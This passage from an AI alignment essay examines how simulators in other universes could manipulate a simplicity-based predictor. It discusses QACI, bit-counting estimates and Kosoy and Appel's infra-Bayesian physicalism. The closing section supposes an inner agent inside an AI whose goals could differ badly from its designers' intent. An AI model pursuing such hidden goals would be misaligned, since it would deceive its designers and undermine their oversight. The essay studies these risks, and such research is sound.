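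The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate model without this property needs more memory than the true one. It therefore covers simulators only by assumption. The penalty would not obviously hinder them, since they could do their research between episodes. As preliminary evidence, the paper compares ten simple control tasks from the OpenAI Gym collection. The smallest good neural networks ranged from 8 units wide for a task with three variables to 1,600 for one with 24. This suggests that larger environments need more memory, but the comparison doesn't test whether a program with simulators needs more memory than an honest one.

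All versions of the theorem allow any finite number of harmful episodes first, so for a question asked only once, they give no better protection than the limits on total error do.

### A record that a search can find

Locating the person could take almost no bits if the program had something unmistakable to search for. Tamsin Leake, an AI alignment researcher, uses this idea in a proposal called QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval). A person receives a question as a computer file, works on it for a fixed interval, and saves an answer. The AI's goal is defined by what the answer file would have contained if the question file had contained a different question. The definition has to locate the two files in a mathematical model of the world, but it doesn't have to locate the person separately.

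If the question file contains a long random string, and the definition quotes that string, programs can search for it without using bits to describe it. The string doesn't have to be very long to be unique. An address at the Planck scale takes 818 bits, and there are fewer than 2^1,000 decoding rules shorter than 1,000 bits, so there are at most 2^1,818 ways to read a string out of the observable universe. A random 2,000-bit string therefore has a probability of about 2^(−182) of turning up by accident.

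The search replaces the 337-bit address with a short instruction to look everywhere. If the simulation includes every quantum branch, the search can also find the right branch, which would otherwise take many more bits to specify. The rule must still describe how a computer stores a file. A second random label could mark the answer.

An unlimited search creates a new problem, however, because the program that counts in binary prints every finite string, including the question file. When only an address could pick out a record, that program needed about as many bits as the record itself. Now the search finds the record without extra bits, and the "answer" is whatever digits come next. A logarithmic charge for time excludes this program only if the random string is much longer. Counting up to a 2,000-bit number takes about 2^2,000 steps, so the counting program has a charged length of little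 more than 2,000 bits. This is still shorter than the physics-level hypothesis, which needs at least 16,000 bits on Hutter's figures. With a string of 200,000 bits, or 25 kilobytes, the charge for counting would exceed even Hutter's upper figure for the laws by 40,000 bits, which is enough to cover the rule that reads the file. The time charge on the physics-level hypothesis would stay near 399 bits. Checking every address on a grid of micrometers and milliseconds adds only about half a bit, because the simulation already takes longer than the search.

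Simulators can copy the record despite its randomness by simulating our world, finding the file and writing the same string in their own world. The search would find their copy as easily as the original. When the definition changes the question, it changes their copy too, so they would see the new question and could write an answer in the place the rule specifies. They wouldn't have to guess an output channel or an input channel, which would have taken about 25 bits each on Cohen's later estimate.

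The record therefore removes the simulators' advantage in the read-out rule, but it also makes their task easier. The result then depends on the difference between the laws of the two universes, the bits needed for targeting, and the chance that the simulators don't try. In Christiano's example with shared laws, the 400-bit lead would largely disappear, and 20 or 40 bits for targeting could then decide the result in favor of the person.

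A further rule, that the search must take the earliest copy of the file, might exclude simulators in our own future. It would find the original, since only somebody who predicted the random string in advance could have written it earlier. The rule would not exclude simulators in another universe, where the original never existed and their copy may be the first. Fixing the laws of physics in the definition would exclude them, but we would have to know the laws exactly, since even a slightly wrong simulation would probably never produce the file.

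### Hypotheses without a read-out rule

Vanessa Kosoy thinks the problem comes from requiring a hypothesis to predict one observer's data. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel call an agent Cartesian if it treats itself as separate from its environment and describes the world only through its own actions and observations. The laws of physics don't mention any particular observer, so they can't serve as a hypothesis for such an agent without a read-out rule.

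Kosoy and Appel give several replies to the objection that it shouldn't take many bits to pick out a computer and translate the state of the universe into its observations. According to the objection, a predictor based on the universal prior should learn this rule quickly, because it needs only about a kilobyte's worth of mistakes to match any predictor of a thousand bits.

Added length may hurt practical learning algorithms much more than it hurts this ideal predictor. For one standard method of learning by trial and error, the time needed for the known guarantee grows with the square of the uncertainty, so ten times as many bits could mean a hundred times as long. The problem is worse for passwords, since a ten-digit password takes only 33 bits to specify but may take ten billion attempts to guess if wrong guesses give no hints.

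The extra bits also matter after learning has ruled out nearly all programs. If one of the remaining programs is simple and contains simulators, an honest program that is 500 bits longer is 3.3 × 10^150 times less probable. New data may distinguish the two only slowly, and a single rare error can be serious.

Kosoy and Appel also suspect that the read-out rule is longer than the laws of physics, whereas Hutter thought the information needed to locate an observer was tiny by comparison. If Kosoy and Appel are right and Hutter's figures for the laws are roughly correct, the rule takes more than 16,000 bits, and simulators with a 600-bit channel would lead by over 15,000 bits instead of 400. Neither side has written the rule out. Hutter's comparison is safest when it covers only the observer's coordinates. Kosoy and Appel also count the translation into observations.

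The problem they describe is not limited to simulators. In the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gives Filan another example, in which somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel goes black. In terms of particles, this is a complicated event with no special role in physics. But "all pixels are black" is a very short description of the AI's data, so a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change at that moment is only slightly longer than one in which they don't. A Cartesian agent must therefore take the change seriously.

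Their alternative describes the universe from outside and has the agent find itself in it. As Kosoy explained to Filan, an agent that knows its own source code can check where in a hypothetical universe that code is running and what inputs it receives there. If that universe is real, the agent should expect to observe those inputs. If the code isn't running anywhere in it, the agent can more or less ignore that universe.

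To make this exact, Kosoy and Appel need to define what it means for physics to run a program. Each of their hypotheses is a joint belief about the physical state of the universe and the outputs of a set of programs. They then use a calculation they call the bridge transform to determine which facts about the programs are present in the physics. Roughly, it identifies which outputs could have been different while the physical state stayed the same. Suppose a hypothesis links a lamp to a program, so the lamp is on if the output is 1 and off if it is 0. Changing the output would change the lamp, so the physics contains that output. If the lamp doesn't depend on the program, the output could change without affecting the lamp, so the lamp doesn't show that the program ran.

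An infra-Bayesian hypothesis expresses uncertainty as a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. This lets the agent use a hypothesis that describes only part of the world, which is useful because no agent can contain a complete model of a universe that includes itself.

Without a read-out rule, the 1,000 and 600 bits in Christiano's example disappear, along with the 400-bit lead. Simulators gain nothing by writing in a convenient place, because the search finds running code wherever it is. They could still run the agent's code on inputs they choose, and a universe in which they do so may have shorter laws than ours. Removing the rule doesn't obviously remove that advantage. Kosoy and Appel present their framework as a cure for the problems of Cartesian agents, but at the time of writing they had established only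 its basic mathematical properties and hadn't proved that such an agent learns faster. They add that the framework seems to put some odd restrictions on what the agent can value.

An AI's goal can reintroduce the same difficulty. If the goal refers to people or diamonds, the AI needs a rule for identifying them from particles. This is another read-out rule, and simulators could arrange their own universe to suit a short version of it. Kosoy and Appel therefore attach value to computations instead of physical objects. For example, an AI that cares about diamonds would care about running programs that simulate the relevant physics.

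This doesn't yet give a definition of a person. The agent can search for itself because it has its own source code, but nobody has the source code of a human. If we had it, we could define the person directly instead of inferring them from a record. If we used the record to choose the code, simulators could compete at that step as before.

### Does the problem go beyond the universal prior?

Kosoy expects other learning methods to have the same weakness, including speed priors, which favor fast programs, and neural networks. She thinks three conditions are enough: the learner prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses refer directly to its own observations, and it can reason about which simple universes exist and what their inhabitants want, a subject she calls metacosmology. She considers it dangerous to hope that the AI never becomes capable of metacosmology, because that hope fails as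 the AI improves.

Steven Byrnes, another AI alignment researcher, doubted that a sensible reasoner would be so easily persuaded. He found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument about simulators, since he would always wonder whether this was the right way to think. He added that people are moved more by what is in front of them than by abstract possibilities, and he was confident that no argument about other universes would make him stab his family. Kosoy replied that we feel this way because we don't know metacosmology. Kosoy argued that if it explained the exact values of physical constants that no other theory could explain, the simulation hypothesis would be much harder to dismiss.

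Byrnes suggested an AI that looks for plans it considers good in every respect, and stops to ask a human when its motives conflict. Kosoy thought the threshold for stopping would be impossible to set. If every small conflict made the AI stop, it would never act. If it ignored explanations below some probability, it would ignore the true one, because it would consider the simulators' explanation astronomically more likely. With a 400-bit lead, for example, the AI would have to take seriously an explanation with a probability of about 4 × 10^(−121).

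He also asked why an AI couldn't adopt Kosoy's own solution, since an equally capable AI with similar priors should also be able to see through the simulators' argument, perhaps by reading her work. Part of her answer was that how strong the argument is depends on who considers it, as in her story of the wizards. Simulators have little reason to target a researcher thinking about the problem, so she and the AI could both reason well and reach different conclusions.

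Kosoy also thought that a Cartesian agent might learn to reason from an outside view. One of its hypotheses could itself be an agent that reasons this way and tries to predict well in order to gain weight. That might protect the AI from simulators, but the inner agent would have its own goals, and she suspected that these could differ badly from what the AI's designers intended.
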